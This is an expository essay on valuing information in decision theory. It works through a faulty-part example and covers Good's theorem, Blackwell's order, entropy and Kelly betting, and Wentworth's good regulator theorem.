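# Valuing information before its usefulness is known

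## What is the value of information, and what must an agent know to calculate it?

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, the value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by deciding after seeing a piece of evidence than by deciding without it. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. The value of information matters to a doctor deciding whether to order a blood test before choosing a treatment, and to an oil company deciding whether to pay for a survey before it drills. Statisticians, economists and AI researchers use the same calculation, whose main parts were developed between the 1920s and the 1960s.

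The calculation suits an agent that knows what it has to decide and what the evidence might show. But much learning happens before the agent knows which decisions it will inform. Students learn algebra without a particular problem to solve. A laboratory may measure how a metal withstands heat years before anyone designs the engine that needs it. A program with little memory has to choose which results to keep before its next task arrives. None of them can learn everything, so they have to judge what is worth learning while its use is still unclear. A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power, so it cannot draw every consequence of what it knows. How well it can value information in advance depends on which parts of the standard calculation it can still carry out and what it can substitute for the rest.

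### The formula

A decision problem consists of the available actions and the payoff of each action in each state of the world. A state is one way things might be that affects the payoffs and is outside the agent's control. For example, a part might be faulty in one state and sound in another. Payoffs are numbers, measured in money or utility. Utility is a scale built so that the agent always prefers the action with the higher average payoff.

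The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each state. It may then see a signal, an observation whose probability depends on the state. (Statisticians also call a signal an experiment.) After seeing the signal, the agent uses Bayes's rule to update its prior to a posterior. The posterior probability of a state is the joint probability of that state and the observed result, divided by the probability of the result.

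Write x for a state, a for an action, s for a possible result of the signal, and u(a, x) for the payoff of action a in state x. An agent that decides now picks the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the average of its payoffs weighted by the probabilities of the states:

Deciding now = maxₐ Σₓ P(x) u(a, x)

An agent that waits will pick the best action for whichever result it sees. It does not yet know which result that will be, so it averages over all of them:

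Deciding after the signal = Σₛ P(s) maxₐ Σₓ P(x | s) u(a, x)

The value of information is the expected utility of choosing the best action after seeing the result, minus the expected utility of the best action chosen now. The "max" over actions is inside the expectation in the first term and outside it in the second, because an agent that waits may choose a different action for each result, while an agent that decides now must choose one action for all of them.

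### A faulty part

A workshop has a machine part that is faulty with probability 0.3. Replacing the part costs 40, whatever its condition. Leaving a faulty part in place costs 100, and leaving a sound one costs nothing.

With no further evidence, replacing the part costs 40 for certain and leaving it costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average, so the workshop leaves it.

Suppose the workshop could find out the part's condition for certain before choosing. With probability 0.3, it would learn that the part is faulty and pay 40 to replace it. Otherwise, it would leave the sound part alone and pay nothing. Its expected loss would be 0.3 × 40 = 12, so perfect knowledge is worth 30 − 12 = 18.

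Real tests are sometimes wrong. One might, for example, raise an alarm on 90% of faulty parts but also on 20% of sound ones.

1. The chance of an alarm is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. The chance of a clear reading is 0.59.
2. After an alarm, the probability of a fault is 0.27 / 0.41, about 0.66. After a clear reading it is 0.03 / 0.59, about 0.05.
3. After an alarm, leaving the part would cost about 66 on average, so the workshop pays 40 and replaces it. After a clear reading, leaving the part costs about 5 on average, so the workshop leaves it.
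4. The expected loss with the test is 0.41 × 40 + 0.59 × 5.08 = 16.4 + 3.0 = 19.4.
5. The test is worth 30 − 19.4 = 10.6.

The same number can be calculated from only the readings that change the workshop's decision. The workshop would have left the part anyway, so a clear reading has no value, but an alarm changes the decision. In 27 cases out of 100 the alarm is right, and the workshop pays 40 instead of 100, saving 60. In 14 cases out of 100 it is false, and the workshop wastes 40 on a sound part. The average gain is 0.27 × 60 − 0.14 × 40 = 10.6.

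*The Value of Information and Control* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) points out that a signal that could never change the decision is worth nothing. This holds even if the signal teaches the agent something. If the workshop instead used a poorer test that catches 60% of faults and clears half of the sound parts, an alarm would raise the probability of a fault from 0.30 to about 0.34. But replacing the part is worthwhile only when that probability is above 0.4, the point at which the average cost of leaving it reaches the replacement cost of 40. The workshop would leave the part whatever the reading, so the poorer test has a value of exactly zero even though it shifts the workshop's beliefs.

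The value of information also depends on the prior. If p is the probability of a fault, perfect knowledge is worth 60p for p up to 0.4 and 40(1 − p) above that. It is worth 3 when p is 0.05, 18 when p is 0.3, and a maximum of 24 when p is 0.4. When p is 0.5, and the workshop is most unsure about the part, it is worth only 20. Information is worth most to an agent that is indifferent between its actions, and an agent can be very unsure about the world yet clearly prefer one action.

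The value of perfect knowledge is also an upper limit on the value of any test. No noisy test of the part can be worth more than 18, so the workshop can turn down any test that costs more without asking how accurate it is. A cheaper test is worth buying only if its value exceeds its cost, as is true of the test above at a cost of 5 but not at 12. Poh and Horvitz (2013) caution in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* that the difference in expected payoff is the most an agent should pay only if the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares about the average amount of money and not about its spread. For a cautious agent, the most it should pay is found by solving for the payment that leaves it exactly as well off with the information as without.

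### Why free evidence cannot lower the expected payoff

The perfect and noisy tests both had values above zero, and the poor test had a value of zero. I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in a three-page note of 1967 that a free signal can't have a value below zero. He was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years before. Ayer considered a bet on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others about the race. If probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence, both figures are correct, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the figure that rests on more evidence. As Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good's answer was that the bettor currently expects to do at least as well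 by deciding with more evidence.

The workshop's numbers already contain the proof. This table splits the expected cost of each action according to the result of the test.

| | Alarm | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the part | 27.0 | 3.0 | 30.0 |
| Replace the part | 16.4 | 23.6 | 40.0 |
| Cheaper action in each column | 16.4 | 3.0 | 19.4 |

Without the test, the workshop has to pick one row and pay its total, but with the test it can pick the cheaper entry in each column. This can never cost more than the best single row, because the workshop can still pick that row's entry in every column.

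The general proof replaces the numbers with symbols.

1. The probability of a result times the posterior probability of a state is the probability of both together: P(s) P(x | s) = P(x, s). So the expected payoff of waiting equals Σₛ maxₐ Σₓ P(x, s) u(a, x).
2. Exactly one result will occur, so P(x) is the sum of P(x, s) over all results. The expected payoff of deciding now therefore equals maxₐ Σₛ Σₓ P(x, s) u(a, x).
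3. The two expressions contain the same terms and differ only in the order of "max" and the sum over results. Let a* be the best single action. For each result, the best action for that result does at least as well as a*.
4. Add up over the results. Waiting does at least as well as a*, which is to say at least as well as deciding now. The two are equal only if some one action is best whatever the result.

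Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. A government that can choose the best tax regime for each state in the country will do at least as well overall as one that must impose the same regime on every state.

The theorem is about expected value. The workshop knows before it runs its test that in 14 cases out of 100 the test will leave it 40 worse off. It runs the test anyway because the gains in the 27 good cases outweigh those losses.

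Several people had the idea before Good. C. D. Broad in 1914 and John Maynard Keynes in 1921 asked why more evidence is better, a problem Keynes called "highly perplexing". Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who died in 1930, solved it in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a two-page manuscript published only in 1990. Ramsey drew a graph of the best expected payoff an agent can get as its probability for some claim runs from 0 to 1, and proved that the curve bends upwards everywhere. A straight line between two points on such a curve lies above it. Evidence moves the agent from its prior to one of several posteriors whose average is the prior, so its expected payoff from seeing the evidence before acting lies on the straight line, above the curve. In the workshop example, the expected loss at the prior of 0.3 is 30 on the curve, but 19.4 on the line between the two posteriors,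 0.05 and 0.66.

Ramsey's agent can adjust its action continuously, so every relevant change of belief slightly shifts the best action, and all relevant evidence has some value. The workshop has only two actions, so its curve consists of two straight pieces that meet at a kink at 0.4, and evidence that cannot move its belief across the kink is worthless.

Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician who had spent the academic year 1929/30 in Cambridge, published a closely related argument in January 1931. She compared two people who make the same long series of bets, one of whom knows more about each event. Torsell illustrates her argument with coins drawn from a bag. Red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue ones 30%, and the average over the bag is 50%, so 40% of the coins must be red. Suppose a bettor wins one unit for each correct call. Someone who cannot see the colours expects to win half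 a unit per toss. Someone who can see them will call heads on red and tails on blue, and expects 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74. Hosiasson first showed that the better-informed bettor actually gains more if the probabilities match the actual frequencies. She then argued from expected gains alone, without requiring the outcomes of the bets to match their probabilities. This second argument is close to Good's, but his result applies to any decision problem and hers to only one kind of betting problem.

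Leonard Savage proved a form of the theorem in 1954, in the book that set out the decision theory Good later used. Good also acknowledged the treatments by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Dennis Lindley (1965).

### What the proof assumes

The proof is short because Good and his predecessors built many assumptions into its setting. Skyrms (1990), in *The Value of Knowledge*, and Ahmed and Salow make them explicit.

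- The evidence costs nothing at all. That excludes money, and it also excludes time and the loss of other opportunities.
- Looking does not alter the state or spoil the available actions. Skyrms illustrates a breach with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Asked whether he is sure that it is dry, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to check.
- The agent is certain that it will revise its probabilities by Bayes's rule and then choose the best action. Someone who expects to misread the evidence, or to pick the worst action out of compulsion, has no such guarantee.
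- The possible results exclude one another, one of them must occur, and the agent can tell which one did.
- The agent weighs each action's payoffs by its probabilities for the states, and does not treat its own choice as evidence about which state it is in.

Each of these can fail, and there are agents who do better not to look even when looking is free.

Good's proof assumes that the agent becomes certain of some definite statement, such as "the alarm sounded". Skyrms, building on work by Paul Graves, showed that the theorem holds without this assumption, as long as the agent trusts the coming change in its beliefs. An agent trusts the change if, supposing that its probability for a claim will be r afterwards, it now gives the claim probability r. The workshop meets this condition, and its two possible posteriors, weighted by their chances, average to the prior of 0.3. Skyrms applies the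 result even to an agent that makes no observation and only thinks a subject over. If the agent expects its thinking to be trustworthy in this way, and to be free, it should expect to gain by thinking before it acts.

### Valuing an answer without having it

An old objection to valuing information in advance is that one seems to need the answer to know what it is worth, and then there would be nothing left to find out. Plato gave the classic version in the *Meno*, where Socrates and Meno try to say what virtue is. In the passage Haslanger reproduces in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, Meno asks how Socrates can search for something when he does not know at all what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates turns this into a dilemma. A man cannot search for what he knows, because he has no need to, or for what he does not know, because he does not know what to look for.

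Kenneth Arrow described a commercial form of the difficulty in 1962, when he asked whether competitive markets put enough resources into invention. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* he wrote of information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information". A buyer cannot tell what to bid until the seller reveals the information, and by then the buyer has in effect acquired it for nothing.

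The formula separates the value of a test result from the value of the test itself. After an alarm, leaving the part would cost the workshop 65.9 on average and replacing it costs 40, so the alarm is worth about 25.9. A clear reading is worth nothing. Before the test, the workshop doesn't know which reading it will get, but it can weight each value by its probability. The value of the test is therefore 0.41 × 25.9 + 0.59 × 0, or 10.6. This means a buyer can settle on a price without seeing the result, and the seller can fully describe the test's error rates without revealing the result.

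The same approach resolves Meno's dilemma, as long as the inquirer has a question. The workshop does not know whether the part is faulty, but it knows that the part is either faulty or sound, and it knows what an alarm and a clear reading look like. Neither half of the dilemma covers an inquirer who knows the possible answers but not which one is true. The requirement that the agent be able to tell which result occurred corresponds to Meno's worry about whether an inquirer would recognize the answer.

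An agent can calculate the average only if it has a description of what it is looking for. The philosophers Gail Fine and Terence Irwin have argued that Meno's challenge depends on the inquirer being in something like a mental blank, with nothing to fix the object of the search. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, calls their suggestion very influential. Someone in that condition has no list of possible answers to average over. Meno's own example, "What is virtue?", is awkward for this calculation because it does not specify its possible answers, as the yes-or-no question "Is this part faulty?" does. According to Scott's chapter *Meno's paradox*, Plato has Socrates respond to the challenge by introducing the theory of recollection, which holds that learning is the recovery of something the soul already knew.

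Part of Arrow's paradox also remains. The buyer of a test needs its error rates, and must trust the seller if there is no other source for them. The problem is harder for an invention, because a list of the possible answers may be most of what is for sale. For example, telling a manufacturer that a certain cheap metal might resist high heat reveals which metal to try. Calculating an average value also doesn't stop a buyer from copying the information and reselling it, which was Arrow's other reason for doubting that a market in information would work well. Arrow noted that buyers may instead go by the average past value of information of the same class. He thought this would lead to poor purchases wherever one item is worth different amounts to different people. The workshop's average covers the possible results of one particular test and accounts for what the workshop would do with each.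 A buyer who goes by past experience doesn't need to know the possible results or how to act on them, but gets a cruder estimate.

### What an agent needs before it can calculate

To put a number on a signal in advance, an agent needs four things, and it may lack any of them.

To calculate the value of information, an agent must know the possible answers. The workshop had two, but a chemist who heats an unfamiliar compound, or an explorer on a new coast, may find something they hadn't listed as a possibility.

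In practice, calculating the value of information requires a prior probability for each state and an estimate of how often each state produces each result. Ahmed and Salow observe that a racing tip can be worth hearing from a tipster one thinks unreliable, as long as one has some opinion about how unreliable he is. On a yes-or-no question, a tipster known to be always wrong is as useful as one known to be always right. The formula can't be applied if one has no opinion about the tipster's reliability.

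The calculation needs a known decision. The figure of 10.6 depends on the costs of 40 for replacement and 100 for a breakdown, as well as on the test. If replacement cost 80, an alarm would no longer justify replacing the part, and a test with the same error rates would be worth nothing. A workshop that did not yet know what it would use the part for, or what a breakdown would cost, could calculate every posterior probability but not the value of the test, because it would not know the payoffs.

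The agent also needs computation that takes no time or effort. A problem with two states, two actions and two test results takes a minute with a pencil. But twenty tests with two results each have more than a million combinations of results, and the agent would have to find the best action for each combination to calculate the value of the whole set. Even consulting one's own records takes effort. Critics could object that Good had justified gathering new evidence but not using all the evidence one already has. He replied that looking through the record of past evidence is itself an observation, which his theorem recommends "provided that the cost is negligible". An agent with a large memory and little time may not meet that condition. The standard theory also gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start, so it assigns zero value to finishing a calculation, however useful the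 result would be to the agent.

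## How can information be ranked before the decision it will serve is known?

A workshop may be able to tell that one test is better than another before it knows what a replacement part or a breakdown will cost, because the better test would serve it at least as well whatever the costs are. In 1951 the American mathematician David Blackwell worked out exactly when such a comparison is possible.

### Blackwell's theorem

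A garbling of a signal is that signal with added noise that does not depend on the state. For example, someone might read each test result, toss a coin, and report the opposite result if it lands tails. Blackwell proved that signal S is at least as valuable as signal T in every decision problem exactly when T is a garbling of S. This ranking of signals is now called the Blackwell order. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) describes it as one ranking with two representations, one based on what signals are worth and the other on how to produce them.

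The workshop's original test, the sensitive test, gives an alarm on 90% of faulty parts and 20% of sound ones. The poorer test gives an alarm on 60% of faulty parts and 50% of sound ones. A workshop that owns the sensitive test can imitate the poorer one by reporting "alarm" with probability 0.614 when the sensitive test gives an alarm and 0.471 when it gives a clear reading. It then reports an alarm on 0.9 × 0.614 + 0.1 × 0.471 = 60% of faulty parts and 0.2 × 0.614 + 0.8 × 0.471 = 50% of sound ones. So the poorer test cannot be better for any decision about the part.

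Half of the theorem holds because an agent with the original signal can add the noise and then do whatever it could have done with the garbling. The other half is harder to prove. It states that if T is not a garbling of S, then T is worth more than S in some decision problem. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give a short proof.

1. Any plan for acting on a signal produces a table of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Let the available actions be "report result 1 of T", "report result 2 of T", and so on.
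2. An agent with T can produce the table that matches T exactly. An agent with S cannot, because a plan that did so would be a recipe for garbling S into T.
3. The tables that S allows form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every mixture of its members, since the agent can randomize between plans. T's table lies outside this set, so a flat surface separates the two.
4. The slopes of that surface are a list of numbers, one for each action in each state. Take them as payoffs. An agent with these payoffs, and with equal prior probabilities for the states, earns more from T's table than from any table S allows.

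The agent can use the order without settling on a prior. If S does at least as well as T in every decision problem under one prior that gives every state a positive probability, it does so under all priors. This is because probabilities and payoffs enter the calculation only as products, so changing the prior has the same effect as changing the payoffs.

One signal can rank higher in the order than another and still be no more useful for a particular problem. Suppose two states are equally likely and a test identifies the true one three times in four. Two independent readings rank above one, because discarding the second leaves a single reading. But an agent that earns 1 for naming the true state gains nothing from the second reading. If the readings agree, the agent gives the same answer it would have given after the first. If they disagree, the two states are again equally likely, so the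 agent can do no better than keep its first answer.

### Why most pairs stay unranked

Suppose another firm sells a strict test, which never raises a false alarm but catches only 60% of faults. The table shows the value of each test at three replacement costs, with a fault probability of 0.3 and a breakdown cost of 100 as before.

| Cost of replacement | Sensitive test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
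| 20 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| 80 | 0 | 3.6 |

Neither test is a garbling of the other. An alarm from the strict test proves that the part is faulty, and adding noise to the sensitive test cannot turn its alarm into proof. To catch 90% of faults with the strict test, a workshop would have to treat three quarters of its clear readings as alarms, and would then reject three quarters of its sound parts.

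The Blackwell order leaves most pairs unranked because it covers every possible payoff. S and T can't be ranked if one decision problem favours S and another favours T, however unlikely either problem is to come up. The lecture notes include a case where ranking is easy. If an agent wants to know one quantity, and both its prior and its instruments' errors are normally distributed, the instrument with less noise is always at least as good. With two unknown quantities, ranking can fail because one instrument may be more precise about the first and the other about the second.

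An agent that can rule out some decision problems can rank more pairs of signals. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes the Lehmann order, which covers only problems where states and actions run from low to high and higher actions give better results in higher states, such as choosing how much to invest in a product of unknown quality. Among the signals it applies to, it ranks every pair that Blackwell's order ranks and some that Blackwell's does not. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) defines robust informativeness, which also extends Blackwell's order but, like the Lehmann order, leaves some pairs unranked.

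### Two signals, three states and two possible problems

Suppose there are three equally likely states, numbered 1 to 3. Signal X shows the agent whether the state is 1, and signal Y shows whether it is 3.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly saying whether the state is 1. With no signal, it says "no" and is right with probability 2/3. With X, it is always right, so X is worth 1/3. With Y, it learns one time in three that the state is 3, and correctly says "no". Otherwise, states 1 and 2 remain equally likely, so it is right half the time. Its overall chance of being right is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as with no signal, so Y is worth nothing to this agent.

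In the mirror-image problem, the agent earns 1 for correctly saying whether the state is 3. Here Y is worth 1/3 and X is worth nothing, so the Blackwell order ranks neither above the other.

Now suppose the agent must choose a signal before it learns which problem it has. It expects the problem about state 1 with probability q and the problem about state 3 with probability 1 − q. X is then worth q/3 and Y is worth (1 − q)/3. X is the better choice when q is above 1/2, and it is worth buying at a price of 0.1 when q is above 0.3. Buying both signals reveals the state and is worth 1/3 whatever q is.

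The same method works for any signals and any collection of problems. Write Q(D) for the probability that problem D will come:

Value of a signal = Σ_D Q(D) × (value of the signal in problem D)

This gives every signal a single number, so any two signals can be compared. In effect, the agent has replaced its unknown decision with a known one that combines all the problems it might face. An action in this combined decision is a plan for what to do in each possible problem, and its payoff is the average across those problems. Good's theorem applies to the combined decision as to any other, so a free signal still cannot have a negative value.

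Payoffs in different problems must be measured on the same scale. If the payoff in the problem about state 3 were 5 instead of 1, Y would be worth 5(1 − q)/3, and X would be the better choice only for q above 5/6. A rare problem with high stakes can therefore determine what is worth learning. The formula also assumes that the coming problem is independent of the state. If the problem about state 1 were more likely to come up when the state was 1, its occurrence would be evidence about the state, and the agent would need joint probabilities for problems and states.

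The agent gives up general agreement. Everyone who maximizes expected payoff can accept Blackwell's conclusion that one signal is better than another, but people who disagree about q may rank X and Y differently without any of them being mistaken.

### Decision problems as curves

Let V(p) be the curve in Ramsey's graph, the agent's best expected payoff when its probability for a claim is p. Each action gives a straight line, and V(p) follows whichever line is highest, so it can bend only upwards. Mathematicians call such a function convex. The value of a signal is the average height of the curve at the posteriors, minus its height at the prior:

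Value of a signal = Σₛ P(s) V(posterior after s) − V(prior)

This gives another way to read Blackwell's theorem. A signal ranked higher in the order spreads the posteriors further around the same prior, which raises the average value of every convex function of the posterior.

Every continuous convex curve also corresponds to a decision problem. At each p, the curve's height is that of its highest tangent. Each tangent can serve as an action, whose payoff is the tangent's height at p = 1 if the claim is true and at p = 0 if it is false. For example, the tangent to V(p) = p² at the point a is 2ap − a². Its payoff is 2a − a², or 1 − (1 − a)², if the claim is true and −a² if it is false. The curve p² therefore corresponds to an agent that has to state a probability a, loses the square of its error, and gets a bonus of 1 whenever the claim is true. With more than two states the tangents are planes,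 and the correspondence still holds under mild technical conditions.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, turned the curve upside down to measure uncertainty. Their "cost of uncertainty" is the same as the value of perfect information, and for the workshop its graph is a triangle that peaks at p = 0.4. They showed that any function of beliefs that bends downwards and is zero at certainty is the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem. Some natural measures of information, such as the straight-line distance between prior and posterior, fail their test because they are not the value of news in any decision problem.

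### Entropy and Kelly's bettor

The best-known measure of uncertainty is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in his theory of communication:

H = −Σₓ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. Because it is concave, it must be some agent's cost of uncertainty. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, had already identified one such agent, a gambler who bets repeatedly, reinvests the winnings, and wants the capital to grow as fast as possible.

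1. The gambler bets a fraction b(x) of the capital on each outcome x. Fair odds return 1/P(x) for each unit bet on the winner, so if x happens the capital is multiplied by b(x)/P(x).
2. Multiplications compound from round to round. The long-run growth rate is therefore the average of log₂ [b(x)/P(x)].
3. After a signal s, the gambler's best policy is to bet in proportion to the posterior, with b(x) = P(x | s). Growth after s is then Σₓ P(x | s) log₂ [P(x | s)/P(x)].
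4. Averaged over the possible signals, this comes to H(prior) − Σₛ P(s) H(posterior after s), the expected reduction in entropy.
5. Without a signal, the best growth rate at fair odds is zero. So the value of the signal, measured in growth, is exactly the expected reduction in entropy.

If a tipster calls evenly matched games correctly 90% of the time, the gambler should stake 80% of the capital on each tip. The capital then grows by 0.53 bits a game, or about 45%. Staking everything each time would give a higher average fortune after any fixed number of games, but the gambler would be certain to go broke eventually.

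The result depends on the gambler's freedom to reinvest and to divide the stake. Kelly imagined a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, so a tip is worth something to him only if it changes which bet that is. Even for investors who want growth, the entropy reduction is only an upper limit on the gain in a general market, according to a result of Barron and Cover cited in *The Efficiency of Investment Information* (Erkip and Cover, 1998). *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) shows that entropy also has a use outside gambling, where it measures the losses of an agent whose penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

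An agent with other payoffs can make serious mistakes by ranking signals by how much they reduce entropy. Signals X and Y each reduce it from 1.58 bits to 0.67 on average, so they rank equally whatever q is, even for an agent certain to face a problem where one of them is worthless. For the workshop, the strict test removes 0.39 bits and the sensitive test 0.33, but the sensitive test is worth twice as much at a replacement cost of 20. Kelly knew that engineers were designing radar detectors to maximize the rate of information when no coding was involved, and he wrote that "without further analysis such a procedure is unjustified".

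### When one problem makes all information more valuable

Blackwell compared signals across all decision problems, but one can also compare decision problems across all signals. Whitmeyer's *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) shows that one agent values every possible signal at least as much as another agent does exactly when the first agent's curve minus the second's is convex, where an agent's curve gives the best expected payoff the agent can get at each belief.

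De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, showed that all information is worth at least as much in problem M as in problem L exactly when M is equivalent to facing L and, separately, some further problem N, and adding the two payoffs. If the curve for M minus the curve for L is convex, it is the curve of some decision problem, which serves as N. Conversely, a signal's value in the joint problem is its value in L plus its value in N, and its value in N cannot be negative.

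Adding an option to an existing decision can make some information less valuable, unlike adding a separate decision. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor is treating a hand that may have a sprain, a simple fracture or a displaced fracture, and can at first only put on a cast or do nothing. Allowing surgery as well makes all information at least as valuable as before, but allowing a cautious programme of exercises does not. When the choice was between a cast and nothing, a doctor who thought a sprain and a break equally likely would have welcomed any evidence. Once exercises are allowed, they are the best choice across a range of middling beliefs, so weak evidence no longer changes the treatment. Surgery avoids this problem because the beliefs at which it is best all previously favoured the same choice, whereas the exercises are best at some beliefs that had favoured a cast and some that had favoured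 doing nothing.

De Lara's theorem means that an agent unsure what it will need never lowers the value of any fact by taking on another, separate task. An agent certain to face both of the three-state problems values X and Y at 1/3 each. If the tasks compete for the same hour or budget, their payoffs do not simply add, and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also leaves many pairs of problems unranked. X is worth more in one of the three-state problems and Y in the other, so neither problem makes all information more valuable than the other does.

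### An agent that may revise its own values

All of this takes the payoffs within each problem as given. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) ask how much an agent gains by working out its own values more precisely before it acts. In their model, the agent does this by splitting a roughly described option into more specific versions. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange. Sharing it looks no better to either of them than fighting for it, until they notice that one way of sharing it gives the arborist the fruit with its seeds and the baker the rind.

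Suppose an agent values an option at 10. It expects that on reflection one version will turn out to be worth 12 and the other 8, but it can't yet tell which. Acting now without specifying a version would give it 10 on average, while reflecting first would let it pick the better version and get 12. London and Mohseni proved that the expected gain from refining one of the agent's best current options is always positive under three main conditions. The agent's present valuation must equal the average of the valuations it expects to reach. It must be uncertain enough about the result that an exact tie between the versions has probability zero. Reflection must not itself reduce the agent's payoff. If each round of reflection does reduce the payoff by a fixed amount, and brings a smaller gain than the last, the agent should stop when the next gain would be smaller than that reduction, which may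 mean not starting.

Good's theorem guarantees only that free evidence does no harm, whereas this one guarantees a gain. The stronger conclusion depends on the assumption that the versions will differ in value and that the agent will be able to choose between them. The agent must also trust its future valuations, so the theorem doesn't apply to someone who expects reflection to corrupt their values. And the agent still has to make a forecast, but it needs probabilities for its own future valuations instead of for the world.

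### Where the probabilities of future problems come from

An agent could try to avoid forecasting by treating all problems alike, but there is more than one way to do that, and they give different rankings. Suppose the workshop knows that a breakdown costs 100 but not what a replacement will cost. If every cost from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the strict test is worth 5.4 and the sensitive test 4.5. If a replacement costs 40, replacing is worthwhile once the probability p of a fault passes 0.4, so weighting every cost equally also weights every such cutoff equally. Averaging the triangular costs of uncertainty over all these cutoffs gives a curve proportional to p(1 − p), which is the cost of uncertainty for the agent with the squared-error penalty.

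The workshop could just as reasonably spread its weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds, ln[r/(1 − r)], where r is the cutoff. The average is then −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is entropy. On this scale, the step from a cutoff of 0.5 to one of 0.73 counts about the same as the step from 0.99 to 0.996. Using entropy therefore gives great weight to decisions that depend on near-certainty. (The weights have no finite total, so strictly they are not a probability distribution.) Both ways of spreading the weight are forecasts of the decisions to come, so neither is neutral.

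Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain may later use that figure to decide about an umbrella, a drive or a bet, without yet knowing which. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) builds on a theorem by Mark Schervish and argues that such a person should score the accuracy of a belief by averaging over the decisions they expect to base on it. The right way to score accuracy will therefore usually differ from one belief to another. This method uses the person's expectations about future decisions but doesn't supply them.

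Ranking information may not require a precise forecast of the decision it will serve. X beats Y for any q above one half, so an agent can choose between them knowing only that the first problem is more likely. The sensitive test is worth more than the strict one at replacement costs between about 5 and 39, and the strict test is worth more from there up to 100. To pick a test, a workshop needs to know only which side of 39 the cost will fall on.

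The agent can also try to find out which problem is coming before it decides what to learn. If it can learn only one of X and Y and thinks the two problems equally likely, either signal has an expected value of 1/6. If it knew the problem first, it would always choose the right signal, and the expected value would be 1/3. Advance notice of the problem is worth the difference, which is 1/6 here and in general is the smaller of q and 1 − q, divided by three. If a signal will still be available after the problem arrives, the agent can get this benefit by waiting, so it needs a forecast only for signals it must learn now or not at all.

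## What should an agent learn and keep if almost any task may come?

An agent that sees its data only once must decide what to keep before it knows its task, and an agent that can't explore later must decide what to gather before it knows. Theorists have worked out how much an agent must keep or gather to be ready for almost any task, and how much less it needs if it can narrow the tasks down.

### What a memory must contain

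In 1970 the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator responds to a system so as to make the outcome as predictable as possible. They proved that a regulator that succeeds, and never randomizes needlessly, always responds the same way to the same state of the system.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objected that this proves much less than the original paper's title claims. A device that merely copied the system's state would count as a "model" of it, and the proof assumes that the regulator can see the whole state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) drops that assumption, but a commenter pointed out that a room thermostat regulates well without modelling anything.

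A thermostat has one fixed task and reads the temperature at the moment it acts, so it has nothing to remember. Wentworth's repair concerns an agent that sees some data, stores a summary of it, and only later learns which "game", or decision problem, it has to play. The payoff depends on the game, the agent's action and the state of the system. Wentworth showed that the agent must store a model if four conditions hold:

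- The agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff in every game.
- The data arrives before the agent learns the game, so the agent has to carry information forward.
- Storage is costly, so the agent keeps as little information as it can without losing any payoff.
- The set of games is "sufficiently rich". For any two different posteriors that the data could produce, at least one game has different best actions under them.

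The proof takes four steps.

1. The agent needs a plan that gives an action for every game. An action's expected payoff depends on the data only through the posterior over the system's state, so data that produce the same posterior have the same best plan. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the best plan is unique.)
2. If two sets of data produce different posteriors, some game has different best actions under them, so their best plans differ.
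3. The agent acts on its summary, so it cannot follow different plans after storing the same summary. Data that produce different posteriors must therefore leave different summaries.
4. Storing different summaries for data with the same posterior would use up memory and gain nothing. So in the smallest adequate memory, two summaries are the same exactly when the posteriors are the same.

The summary is therefore the posterior, written in some code.

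Suppose the workshop checks its part twice with a cheap gauge that is right three times in four, whether the part is faulty or sound. The workshop writes a note, erases the readings, and later finds out whether a replacement will cost 40 or 20. As before, the prior probability of a fault is 0.3 and a breakdown costs 100.

| Readings | Chance | Probability of a fault | Best action at 40 | Best action at 20 |
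|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two alarms | 0.21 | 0.79 | Replace | Replace |
| One alarm | 0.38 | 0.30 | Leave | Replace |
| No alarm | 0.41 | 0.05 | Leave | Leave |

The gauge can produce four sequences of readings, but the note only has to record one of three values, because the order of the readings doesn't affect the posterior. The workshop can write "two alarms" instead of 0.79. If it knew that the cost would be 40, it could write just "replace" or "leave".

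### How rich the set of games has to be

A choice between replacing and leaving has a single cutoff, so it separates only posteriors on opposite sides of it. Two such games are enough to separate the three posteriors in the table, and a hundred posteriors would take 99. But one game can separate them all if it has enough actions. The agent with the squared-error penalty, for example, has a different best answer for every posterior. If every game depends only on whether the part is faulty, the workshop has no reason to remember the part's colour, however many games there are, unless the colour is evidence of a fault.

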